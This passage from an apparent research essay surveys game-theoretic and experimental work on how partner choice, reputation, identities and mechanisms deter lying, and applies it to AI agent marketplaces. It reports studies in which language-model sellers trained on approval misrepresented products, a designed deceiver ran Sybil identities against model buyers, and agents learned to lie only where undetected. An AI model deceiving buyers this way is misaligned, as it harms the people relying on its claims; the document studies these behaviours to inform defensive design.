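Juries and rating systems need somebody to run them, but a buyer who catches a seller lying can shop elsewhere without having to prove anything. This freedom to pick, refuse or leave partners deters lying if better partners are available and the liar can't easily replace a lost customer. The liar must also stay recognisable, or its next partner won't know about the lie.

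### Competition to be chosen

Biologists use the term "biological market" for a setting in which organisms exchange goods or services and can choose their trading partners. The bobtail squid, for example, hosts light-producing bacteria. According to *Biological trade and markets*, the squid's defences admit only bacteria that use the resources needed to get past them, and these bacteria give off light as a by-product. The trade lasts without a contract because the squid is selective about its partners.

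In a market, what each side must offer depends on the other side's alternatives. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* describes a field experiment in which low-ranking wasps foraged less for their group when they had more opportunities to join other groups. A seller with many buyers can likewise offer each one less, because losing one does little harm.

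When partners are scarce, agents compete to be chosen. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes an experiment by Barclay and Willer in which two people could each donate up to $10 in a joint game, and a third person then joined one of them. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) reports that people in such experiments are more generous when an observer will choose between them than when partners are fixed or random. These results concern generosity, but the same competition can reward honesty if buyers prefer sellers whose past claims were true.

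### Leaving or punishing

An agent with no alternative partner can respond to cheating only by retaliating or giving up on cooperation. Arai and colleagues argue that when alternatives are plentiful, retaliation wastes time the agent could spend with a better partner. A reputation for punishing can also put off future partners.

They tested whether people behave this way, using a trust game with 519 participants in the United States and 520 in Japan. In both countries, people who thought others around them could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. These beliefs came from the participants' everyday lives, so other differences between the participants could explain the pattern.

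*Game theory in biology* points out that the freedom to leave also helps cheats, who can exploit one partner after another. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models both effects. In its prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by b. Each pair stays together for the next round with probability δ, unless either agent chooses to leave. New partners know nothing about each other's past.

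Suppose b = 3 and δ = 0.8. If everybody cooperates from the start, each agent earns 2 per round. An agent that defects and then leaves earns 3 per round, because it always finds another trusting partner. A population that trusts strangers immediately is therefore unstable.

Agents can protect themselves by defecting in the first round of each partnership and cooperating after that. They then average 1.6 per round. The table shows what a lone defector would average among them, depending on how its partners respond when it defects in the second round.

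| Partners' response | Defector stays | Defector leaves |
|---|---|---|
| They leave | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| They stay and defect from then on | 0.48 | 1.33 |

Retaliation punishes a defector more harshly than leaving does, but only if the defector stays. Leaving has another advantage when defectors are more common. Cooperators stay together, so the pool of agents looking for partners fills up with defectors, who mostly meet one another.

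Retaliating against a partner who defects is better than leaving when a replacement would very probably defect too. Graser and colleagues compared the two responses in populations that also contained persistent defectors. They proved that retaliating beats leaving only where defectors are already on course to take over. In their simulations, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42%, although this figure depends on the range of benefits they tested. Their agents never made mistakes, so none lost a good partner by accident.

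### Learners that choose their partners

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether reinforcement learners could discover these benefits. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and its partner got 0. In every round, each agent saw the last move of all the others and chose a partner, which couldn't refuse. One neural network chose partners and another chose moves, and both learned only from the game's payoffs. The agents sent no messages, so the experiment measured cooperation rather than honesty.

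With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they went through four phases.

| Phase | Starts around episode | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | To defect, while choosing partners poorly |
| 2 | 2,500 | To pick partners that had just cooperated, and exploit them |
| 3 | 5,000 | To retaliate against exploiters and cooperate with cooperators |
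| 4 | 15,000 | To keep cooperating, mostly by playing tit-for-tat |

In the second phase, better partner choice made exploitation easier. Cooperators persisted partly because other agents selected them more often, which gave them more chances to meet a partner that also cooperated. An exploited cooperator also earned 0, so it lost nothing from the extra game. If being exploited had carried a loss, being selected more often would have hurt cooperators in this phase, and learning might have stalled.

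By about episode 10,000, mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents selected had cooperated in their last game. But agents could see only a potential partner's last move, so a tit-for-tat agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself and was selected less often. Image scoring has the same flaw. Agents that always cooperated earned the most in the third phase, because they benefited from the punishment of defectors without losing invitations.

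Partner choice also works only if partners differ. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied learners that gradually adjust their probability of cooperating. Defecting gains an agent c in each round, and a partner's cooperation is worth b. If agents always keep their partners, or always change them, the population learns to defect. If pairs stay together only when both have cooperated, then over two rounds cooperation rises on average when

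b × variance > 2c,

where the variance measures how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating.

If b = 3, c = 0.1 and everybody cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperation falls. If instead half of the agents cooperate 80% of the time and the rest 20%, the variance is 0.09 and the left side is 0.27, which is more than 0.2, so cooperation rises. Cooperating helps an agent keep a partner who is probably better than average, but this has no benefit if all partners are alike. Identical learners can still move away from defection if chance makes them different. In simulations, Russell and colleagues found that larger learning steps created enough variety for a group of cooperators to form.

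Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, combined partner choice with punishment. Learning agents in groups of five received partners at random or chose them by public reputation, then played ten rounds. After each round, they could punish their partner. In some groups, bystanders could punish as well or instead.

When punishing a defector left the punisher 3 worse off, no group learned to punish or cooperate, even with partner choice. When it left the punisher 2 better off, every group learned to cooperate. Adding partner choice to direct punishment then raised cooperation further and smoothed out recurring dips. But before about episode 140, agents that could punish their partners often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation.

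The two experiments leave open whether partner choice alone would have succeeded with more training. It failed in the later experiment when punishing was unprofitable, which seems to contradict the 2019 result. But those runs lasted only 2,000 episodes, and the agents in the 2019 experiment had not learned to cooperate by that point either. The later agents also chose a partner once every ten rounds instead of every round.

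### Choosing by record and choosing by pitch

The learners in these experiments chose partners based on what each candidate had done. People often rely instead on what a candidate says about itself, as the client did in the Bidding Arena. Competition to be chosen then rewards persuasive claims, whether or not they are true.

Letting buyers choose between sellers can favour lying or honesty, depending on whether buyers look up how each seller's past claims turned out. Suppose two sellers each win half of the buyers and earn 2 per sale. If a false claim raises one seller's share to 60%, that seller earns an extra 0.2 per buyer in the market, and its rival has a reason to make the same claim. If buyers look up past claims, however, the false claim drives away later buyers.

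El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from choices based on pitches. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news. In the sales task, 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini compared two pitches for the same product.

One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' pitches for 1,024 new products with the original descriptions. The table gives the results for sales.

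| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, imitation and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, imitation and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Repeated checks of the untrained Llama model gave figures between 1.76% and 2.54%, so a difference this small could be noise. Qwen's misrepresentations rose more, but its sales hardly changed. The sales results therefore don't show that false claims won customers.

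The evidence is stronger for social media, where one version of Qwen won 57.5% of contests and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the same training, Llama also gained popularity, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou built the audience differently, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

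They also asked people to compare product pitches. The raters preferred a trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They judged only the text and never received a product, so they could not discover a false claim by using it.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but training rewarded only approval. A false claim could lower the reward only if the simulated customers disliked or suspected it. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. A customer who saw only the pitch had no reason to object. El and Zou suggest that real users might do better than simulated ones because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

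### Cheap pseudonyms

Choosing sellers by their records protects buyers only if each record stays attached to its seller. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an illness to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and banished her, she joined other groups and told new stories.

Friedman and Resnick modelled a community whose members play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can look up a name's entire history, but anyone can switch to a new name for free.

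If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just broken the rules. When players can change names freely, one can defect and then return as a newcomer. The community could deter this if everyone defected after any offence, but then one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cooperate with one another but sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. If α = 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average. In a large community with few mistakes, veterans must then defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer earns an average of −0.05 in its first round, compared with 1.06 for a veteran. Cheating gains a veteran 1 immediately, but there is a 90% chance that it will still be playing in the next round and lose 1.11 by starting again as a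 newcomer, so the expected loss cancels the gain.

This arrangement lowers the community's average payoff from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is 0.95 when α = 0.1 and 0.89 when α = 0.2. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers to make a fresh start unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer payoffs from newcomers to veterans. Honest newcomers suffer because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

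Real communities have similar customs. When strangers met online to trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without an established reputation had to send a card first, so the newcomer bore the risk that the veteran's promise to send one back was false.

### The price of a new name

A platform can charge an entry fee instead of relying on its members to mistreat newcomers. The earlier seller example, where a believed lie gains g = 3 and the buyer discovers it with probability q, shows how large the fee must be. Suppose an exposed seller can pay F to restart under a new name in the next round, and future trade is otherwise unaffected.

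An honest sale still brings 2 + δV, where V is an honest seller's expected total, while a lie now brings 2 + g + δ(V − qF). Honesty therefore pays if

F ≥ g/(δq).

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a new name must cost at least 6.7.

| Detection probability q | Smallest restart cost that deters lying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 1/2 | 6.7 |
| 1/4 | 13.3 |
| 1/6 | 20 |
| Below 1/6 | none |

A fee cannot help when q is below 1/6, because V is only 20 at δ = 0.9 and an exposed liar would leave the market rather than pay more than that for a new name. The detection threshold is the same in the original example, where exposure ended all future trade.

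Honest sellers must also pay the fee. One that expects to make only three sales would earn 6, so a fee of 6.7 would keep it out. If 5% of an honest seller's sales end with buyers wrongly accusing and expelling it, the fee needed to deter lying at q = 0.5 rises to 7.4, and the seller must pay it again after each expulsion.

Friedman and Resnick point out that one fee may not suit everyone. In their example, wealthy players care about a unit of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. If α = 0.1, deterring a wealthy player takes a fee of about 111. A poor player expects to gain only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation, so it wouldn't join. As an alternative, they propose that a trusted intermediary issue each person only one certified pseudonym per community. This prevents certified members from starting again while keeping their identities private.

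### One deceiver behind nine sellers

Besides whitewashing a damaged name, a deceiver can use several names at once. These Sybil identities look like independent agents, but one party controls them all. At δ = 0.9, the seller in the example has future trade worth 18. If it splits that trade equally among nine names, each carries only 2, less than the 3 the seller gains from a lie. Lying is then profitable even if buyers always detect it, unless they can connect the names.

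*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether language-model buyers could cope with both tactics. In its simulated market, 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. Across runs, one deceiver controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars were in poor condition, but its listings described them as better and used different writing styles to look unrelated. The researchers designed the deceiver to lie, so the experiment tests the buyers' defences, not whether sellers choose honesty.

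Buyers saw up to five listings per round, with prices and seller reputations. A reputation was the share of the last ten votes that were favourable. The deceiver retired any identity whose reputation fell below 0.3 and opened a new one, which started at 0.8. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while the deceptive identities averaged between 0.4 and 0.5. Opening a new identity therefore cost the deceiver nothing and gave it a better reputation than its typical identity had, so F, in the notation of the seller example, was below zero.

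The deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue when it had three deceptive identities. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The nine deceptive identities made up three-quarters of the sellers, so buyers evidently avoided much of the fraud. They also became more reluctant to buy anything, and bids fell from about ten per round with three deceptive identities to six with nine.

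Karten and colleagues concluded that the buyers didn't systematically use the large gap in reputations. A buyer that dealt only with sellers rated above 0.9 would have avoided every newly opened identity, but it would also have shut out any honest newcomer starting at 0.8. Shutting out newcomers this way is another form of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Instructing Gemini buyers to compare each listing's price, description and seller reputation cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% when there were six deceptive identities. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to be a more careful buyer. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, but its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17% and 33% during training. Some of its protection from fraud may therefore have come from passing up honest offers.

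### Copies and labels

A human trader can open several accounts, but has only so much time to run them. An AI agent's operator can copy the agent and run every copy at once. If the copies share the same model and instructions, their behaviour will be similar, so a lie by one is evidence about all of them. Buyers who see only separate account names can't use that evidence, and they may mistake ten favourable reviews from ten copies for ten independent opinions.

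The opposite problem arises when the name stays the same but the agent changes. An operator can build up a good record with a careful model, then replace it with a cheaper one or give it new instructions. Buyers will continue to trust the name, although its record comes from the earlier agent. Human businesses can do something similar. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which skilled owners sell their trading names to less skilled ones.

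When a platform closes an account for lying, the model's weights don't change, and an operator that can open another account has little reason to change the model's instructions. In a population that learns from payoffs, the closure deters lying only if it reduces the operator's earnings or the reward that trains the model. A record tied to the operator can impose this loss across many accounts. But buyers also need to know when the operator has changed the model or its instructions, because the old version's honest record may be weak evidence that the new version is honest.

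## Whether learners arrive at honesty

Penalties for lying, repeated dealings, reputation and lasting identities can all make lying a losing strategy in a population that is already honest. But learners usually start with other behaviour, often random, and move towards whatever earns more reward at the time. The population may settle into silence or a mixture of honest and dishonest agents, or it may never settle. Even learners that end up telling the truth may have learned only to recognise when lying benefits them.

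### Stable but hard to reach

Communication can fail to develop even when nobody has a reason to lie. In David Lewis's 1969 signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a message, and both agents gain if the receiver chooses the act that fits the state. Only perfect communication is evolutionarily stable. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, describe replicator dynamics that start from random populations. With two equally likely states, essentially every population learns to communicate perfectly. With three, about 5% end up with only partial communication. When one of two states is nine times as likely as the other, communication is far from certain.

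The last case is difficult because a receiver that ignores every message and always prepares for the common state is right 90% of the time. Responding to a message improves on this only if senders are more than nine times as likely to send it in the rare state as in the common one. But senders gain nothing from being that clear if the receiver ignores their messages.

Conflicting interests make honesty even harder to reach. Huttegger and Zollman studied the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child signals its need to a parent. In the cases they studied where honest signalling was the only evolutionarily stable strategy, it was still less likely to evolve than silence, and in some cases fewer than 20% of random populations reached it. They doubt that a high signalling cost explains the honesty we observe if it makes honesty stable but also unlikely to evolve.

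Kane and Zollman found that honest signalling can be very hard to evolve unless the signal costs close to the minimum that deters bluffing. The earlier example, in which a meal was worth 0.7 to a needy child and the minimum cost was 0.2, shows why. At that minimum, a needy child gains by signalling if the signal raises its chance of a meal by more than 29 percentage points. At a cost of 0.6, the signal must raise that chance by more than 86 points, so parents must respond to nearly every signal before any child has a reason to send one.

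### What reinforcement learners do instead

Catteeuw and Manderick's reinforcement learners often gave food without waiting for a signal, instead of signalling honestly. They never signalled honestly in games where another equilibrium was better than the honest one for one side and no worse for the other, so they lost nothing by missing the honest equilibrium in those games.

The learners also signalled honestly some of the time in games where full honesty was unstable. In one such game, signalling reduced the sender's chance of survival by 10%, and each agent valued the other's survival a quarter as much as its own. Needy senders almost always signalled, and healthy ones bluffed about half the time. Receivers gave to about 90% of the senders that signalled and to none that stayed silent.

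The payoffs don't support Catteeuw and Manderick's description of this mixture as an equilibrium. Half of the senders were needy, so a third of signals were bluffs. At that rate, a receiver averages a payoff of 1.06 by refusing a signaller and 1.025 by giving. In an equilibrium of this game, healthy senders would bluff only about 16% of the time, and receivers would give to about 62% of signallers.

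The way the agents learned may explain why receivers were so generous. Giving to a signaller always brought a receiver the same payoff, while the payoff from refusing depended on whether the signaller was needy. After refusing several needy signallers, a receiver would underestimate the value of refusing and seldom try it again, because it experimented in only 1% of games. Learners like these can stay more trusting than equilibrium theory predicts, which leaves more room for lying.

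Greater conflict sometimes made senders more honest. As relatedness fell from about 0.3 to 0.2, healthy senders bluffed less, because receivers that cared less about the sender tolerated fewer bluffs. When relatedness fell slightly further, receivers stopped giving and communication ended abruptly.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi overstated the results of their 2025 simulations when they concluded that the Sidney game provides no incentive for honest signalling. In the runs they report, the sender was either always needy or never needy, so a signal had nothing to reveal. When they argue that signalling never benefits the sender, they also hold the receiver's response fixed, which removes the only reason to signal.

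In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied a different game, in which workers use education to signal their ability to employers. Fully honest equilibria were again unlikely to emerge, and partly informative mixtures played an important role.

### Why independent learners defect

Social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma pose a further problem for agents that learn independently, because each treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability s. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the learner's expected reward in one round is

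3ps + 5(1 − p)s + (1 − p)(1 − s).

The learner's payoff falls at a rate of 1 + s as p rises. Whatever the partner does, the learner earns more by cooperating less, so both agents drift towards defection.

Repeated play doesn't necessarily stop the drift toward defection. Retaliation would make defection unprofitable, but a partner that begins by choosing at random doesn't retaliate, so both agents can learn to defect before either learns to respond to the other. After that, an agent gains almost nothing if it alone becomes willing to reciprocate.

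In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which makes each agent take account of its partner's learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' strategies, an ordinary learner tries to increase its reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step will make. This change depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a strategy that teaches its partner to cooperate.

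Suppose the agent's probability of cooperating is higher by m after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. By cooperating, the partner loses at most 2 now and gains at least 3m in the next round. If both rounds count equally, the partner learns to cooperate once m is above 2/3. An independent learner has no reason to create this difference, because the benefit comes only after the partner has changed its behavior. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents mostly learned to play tit-for-tat, while independent learners mostly defected.

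In its basic form, LOLA assumes that an agent knows how its partner learns. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues relaxed this assumption in work presented in 2025. They trained agents with long memories that could detect signs of their partners' learning from past rounds. These agents learned to cooperate in several social dilemmas.

These experiments measured cooperation, and the same foresight could make a sender either more or less honest. A sender that anticipates how receivers learn has a reason to tell the truth until they trust it, but may then have a reason to lie.

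### Trust makes room for liars

When nearly every message in a population is true, receivers do well to believe messages without checking them, so a rare liar succeeds. As lies become common, receivers grow suspicious and lying earns less. Biologists call this frequency dependence, because the payoff to a strategy depends on how common it is. It can hold a population at a stable mixture of honest and dishonest agents.

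Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, studied mixtures of honest animals and bluffers in a model of animal contests. Honest animals give one signal if they are strong and another if they are weak, and both signals are free. A weak animal that bluffs can scare off an honest weak rival, but a strong rival may attack it. Bluffing becomes less useful as bluffers become more common, because they meet fewer honest weak animals.

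Earlier simulations by Helgesen and colleagues had produced almost no signalling. Számadó allowed the same full set of 36 strategies and found that both honest populations and stable mixtures evolved. The results depended most on the range of payoffs and on the starting population. Populations that began with a random selection of the 36 strategies usually ended without signals, while those that began with only eight, including the honest ones, developed signalling much more often.

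Számadó argues that the narrower start is more realistic because animal signals develop from cues that already carry information, such as the first movements of an attack. In a population without such cues, signalling would still be unlikely to begin.

### A mixture that lasts

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, show how cooperation can create an opportunity for deceivers. Their model includes conditional cooperators, who try to help only other cooperators; open defectors, who never help; and deceivers, who never help but hide it. Deceivers may misrepresent their past actions or current intentions, so the model bears on honesty as well as cooperation.

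In their example, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1.5. Cooperators help open defectors by mistake 20% of the time. If hiding a defection lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.1 and cooperators miss a fixed share of hidden defections, no mixture of strategies lasts. Deceivers can invade when that share is above two-thirds, but once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to deceive. Open defectors then take over because they avoid the 0.1 loss.

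A mixture can last if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. Let x be the share of cooperators, with deceivers making up the rest, and suppose that cooperators miss a share x of hidden defections. When a deceiver meets a cooperator, it gets help with probability 0.2 + 0.8x. The average payoffs are

cooperator: x − 0.5(0.2 + 0.8x)(1 − x)

deceiver: 1.5x(0.2 + 0.8x) − 0.1.

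The cooperator's payoff minus the deceiver's simplifies to 0.4x(1 − 2x), so the replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · 0.4x(1 − 2x).

Cooperators become more common when x is below 1/2 and less common when it is above. The population therefore settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. The table also shows what a lone open defector would earn.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Deceiver's payoff | Open defector's payoff |
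|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

An open defector can't invade the stable mixture, but the mixture's members earn only 0.35 each, compared with 1 if everybody cooperated. Deceivers become much rarer when hiding a defection lowers their payoff more. If it lowers their payoff by 0.3, they make up only 19% of the stable mixture. They disappear at 0.5, because hiding a defection then lowers their payoff as much as helping would.

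McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species. They scored each species on whether its members form coalitions, share food and care for others' young. Species with higher scores had more reported cases of deception, even after the researchers allowed for brain size and for how much each species had been studied. But almost all of these reports were anecdotal, so they treat the result as only initial support for their theory.

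*The evolution of deception*, a 2021 paper by Stefan Sarkadi and colleagues, also models deceivers as agents that appear to cooperate, but in a public-goods game. In such a game, penalties based on appearances punish open free riders but not deceivers, so they could turn free riders into deceivers without increasing contributions.

### The price of being able to deceive

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), agents' preferences evolve along with their ability to deceive. An agent can give up k of its payoff to become more sophisticated, which lets it deceive a naive partner with probability P. A deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When deception fails, the agents see each other's preferences.

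Heller and Mohlin proved that in most games only the outcome with the highest total payoff can be stable. If agents can also punish those who depart from it, it is stable only when

gain from deviating ≤ k/P,

at whatever level of sophistication makes k/P smallest. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If sophisticated agents deceive naive ones half the time, mutual cooperation is stable only if sophistication costs at least 1.

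When agents give up less payoff than this to be sophisticated, the population has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that it would cycle between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and periods when agents of differing sophistication coexist and do worse. This fits McNally and Jackson's finding that no mixture lasts when deceivers succeed at a fixed rate. In Heller and Mohlin's model, too, deception doesn't become harder as it spreads.

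Agents learning in games often fail to settle on fixed strategies. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) describes an argument by Papadimitriou and Piliouras that game theorists should study whatever outcomes learning produces, even if they aren't Nash equilibria. If a population cycles between strategies, asking how often messages are reliable may be more useful than asking whether honesty is stable.

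### A disposition or a rule

An agent that tells the truth when lying would not increase its reward may have become honest in general, or it may have learned to lie only when lying does increase its reward. Its behaviour under those incentives doesn't distinguish the two.

The earlier seller earns 2 from an honest sale and an extra 3 from a believed lie, with δ = 0.9. Suppose buyers can check half of its goods, and discover 40% of the lies about them, but can never check the other half. If the seller can't tell which goods buyers can check, its lies face an average detection probability of 20%. This is above the threshold of 1/6, so it does best to be honest about everything and earns 20 in total. If it can tell, it lies only about the goods that buyers can't check, and earns 35.

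This example supports the view that agents learn only a rule from incentives. Reward depends on what agents do in the situations they meet. If lying earns more in some of those situations, a seller that recognises them and lies only in them earns more than one that is always honest. If lying never earns more, the two sellers earn the same, so reward does not favour the honest disposition. In the example, general honesty wins only if telling the goods apart would reduce the seller's payoff by more than 1.5 per round.

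Heller and Mohlin's model suggests an exception. In its stable populations, agents have preferences that lead them to cooperate with one another even when defecting would bring a higher material payoff. These preferences survive because partners who aren't deceived can see them and respond. Incentives can therefore favour a real disposition if others can detect it and faking it is hard enough.

For many purposes, it is enough for an agent to learn a rule of being honest when lying is penalised. A buyer who wants an accurate description does not need the seller to value honesty for its own sake, as long as lying would lose the seller money. But an agent following this rule may lie when the incentives lapse, as in a known last round or a new market without ratings. If it gets better at recognising such situations, it will also lie more often, even if its environment stays the same.

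Some animals adjust their signals to the situation. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* describes low-ranking chimpanzees that exaggerate their distress calls when a bystander outranks their attacker and might step in. Being watched makes these calls less accurate because the audience makes exaggeration worthwhile.

The experiments with language models also suggest a rule. Yang and colleagues' sellers fabricated when they faced no penalty, and did so again once their ratings recovered. In the Bidding Arena, deceptive strategies transferred to new scenarios better than honest ones. But these agents' weights stayed fixed, and rewarding honesty throughout training might have a more lasting effect.

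Evidence from people suggests that habits can outlast the incentives that formed them. In an experiment published in 2016, Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that either encouraged or discouraged cooperation, followed by one-off games with strangers. Participants from the cooperative setting were more generous and trusting in the one-off games, although they no longer had anything to gain by it. The effect appeared mainly among participants who relied on rules of thumb, and the experiment did not measure truthfulness.

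## Building the features into agent ecosystems

An agent that has learned only to avoid unprofitable lies will be honest only where lying is unprofitable. Designers of marketplaces and protocols for AI agents can try to make it so, but they need to know what each feature depends on to work and whether it might also help agents collude against the people they serve.

### What a designer can change

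In general form, the seller's inequality is

g ≤ q · (E + L),

where E is any deposit or penalty that an exposed liar forfeits and L is the value of the trade it loses. The table applies this to each feature.

| Feature | Term it changes | What a designer would build | Condition it needs | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs that fall on liars | Raises E or lowers g | Deposits on claims, contracts with penalties | Proving a claim false costs less than the deposit | Liars leave the deposit off; wrong verdicts hurt honest sellers |
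| Repeated dealings | Raises L through δ | Long-lived accounts with no announced end | Future trade is worth more than the lie | A known last round |
| Observability | Raises q | Delivery checks, logs, inspections | The check covers the fact that the claim was about | Visible acts leave hidden facts hidden |
| Reputation | Raises L by adding other buyers | A shared record of ratings from real customers | Raters are truthful and buyers use the record | Fake, bought or retaliatory ratings |
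| Partner choice | Makes the threat to L real | Open listings and easy switching | Better partners exist, and buyers choose by record | Choosing by sales pitch rewards false claims |
| Lasting identities | Stops liars from escaping L | IDs tied to an operator, entry fees | A new name costs at least g/(δq) | Whitewashing, Sybil identities, sold accounts |

Because q multiplies both the deposit and the value of future trade, adding a deposit and raising q can together make honesty pay even when neither would alone. Suppose g = 3 and future trade is worth 2. With a deposit of 4 and q = 0.3, a liar expects to lose 1.8. With no deposit and q = 0.6, it expects to lose 1.2. Both losses are smaller than g, so lying still pays. With the deposit and q = 0.6, the expected loss is 3.6, which exceeds g, so honesty pays.

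### Four mechanisms compared

Few experiments test several of these features on the same agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. All of these models are weaker than the best current ones, and the experiment measured cooperation, not truthfulness.

The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other decided whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from $2 to $5. If both chose $5, each earned $5, but if one undercut the other by a dollar, it earned $6 and the other earned $2. Each seller then had a reason to undercut the other again, until both chose $2 and earned $2.

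Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues compared the plain games with four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with probability δ = 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
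- **Mediation.** Players could let a third party choose their moves, following a plan that everyone knew in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree to binding payments that depended on what each of them did.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how mediators and contracts work. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns nothing. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but defect for a player that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player then earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 by not delegating. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A contract could instead make a lone defector pay its partner 2. The defector would end up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating would be better whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 has this effect.

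The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation they achieved, averaged over the four games.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not tested |
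| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism if future payoffs matter enough, so the differences between mechanisms come from how the models behaved. The gap between repetition and mediation is uncertain, because the figure for repetition has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way.

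Repeated play lost much of its effect when partners changed. One reason is that a good record earned little reward. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. Giving models fuller records made the results worse, even though an observer needs them to recognise a justified refusal. Cooperation under reputation also rose when δ was lower, although the incentives should have made it fall. A designer therefore can't assume that accurate records will lead agents to use a reputation system as the theory requires.

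Contracts produced the largest total gains but divided them unevenly. The Gemini version without reasoning earned 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56%. Scores above 100% were possible because contracts moved points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

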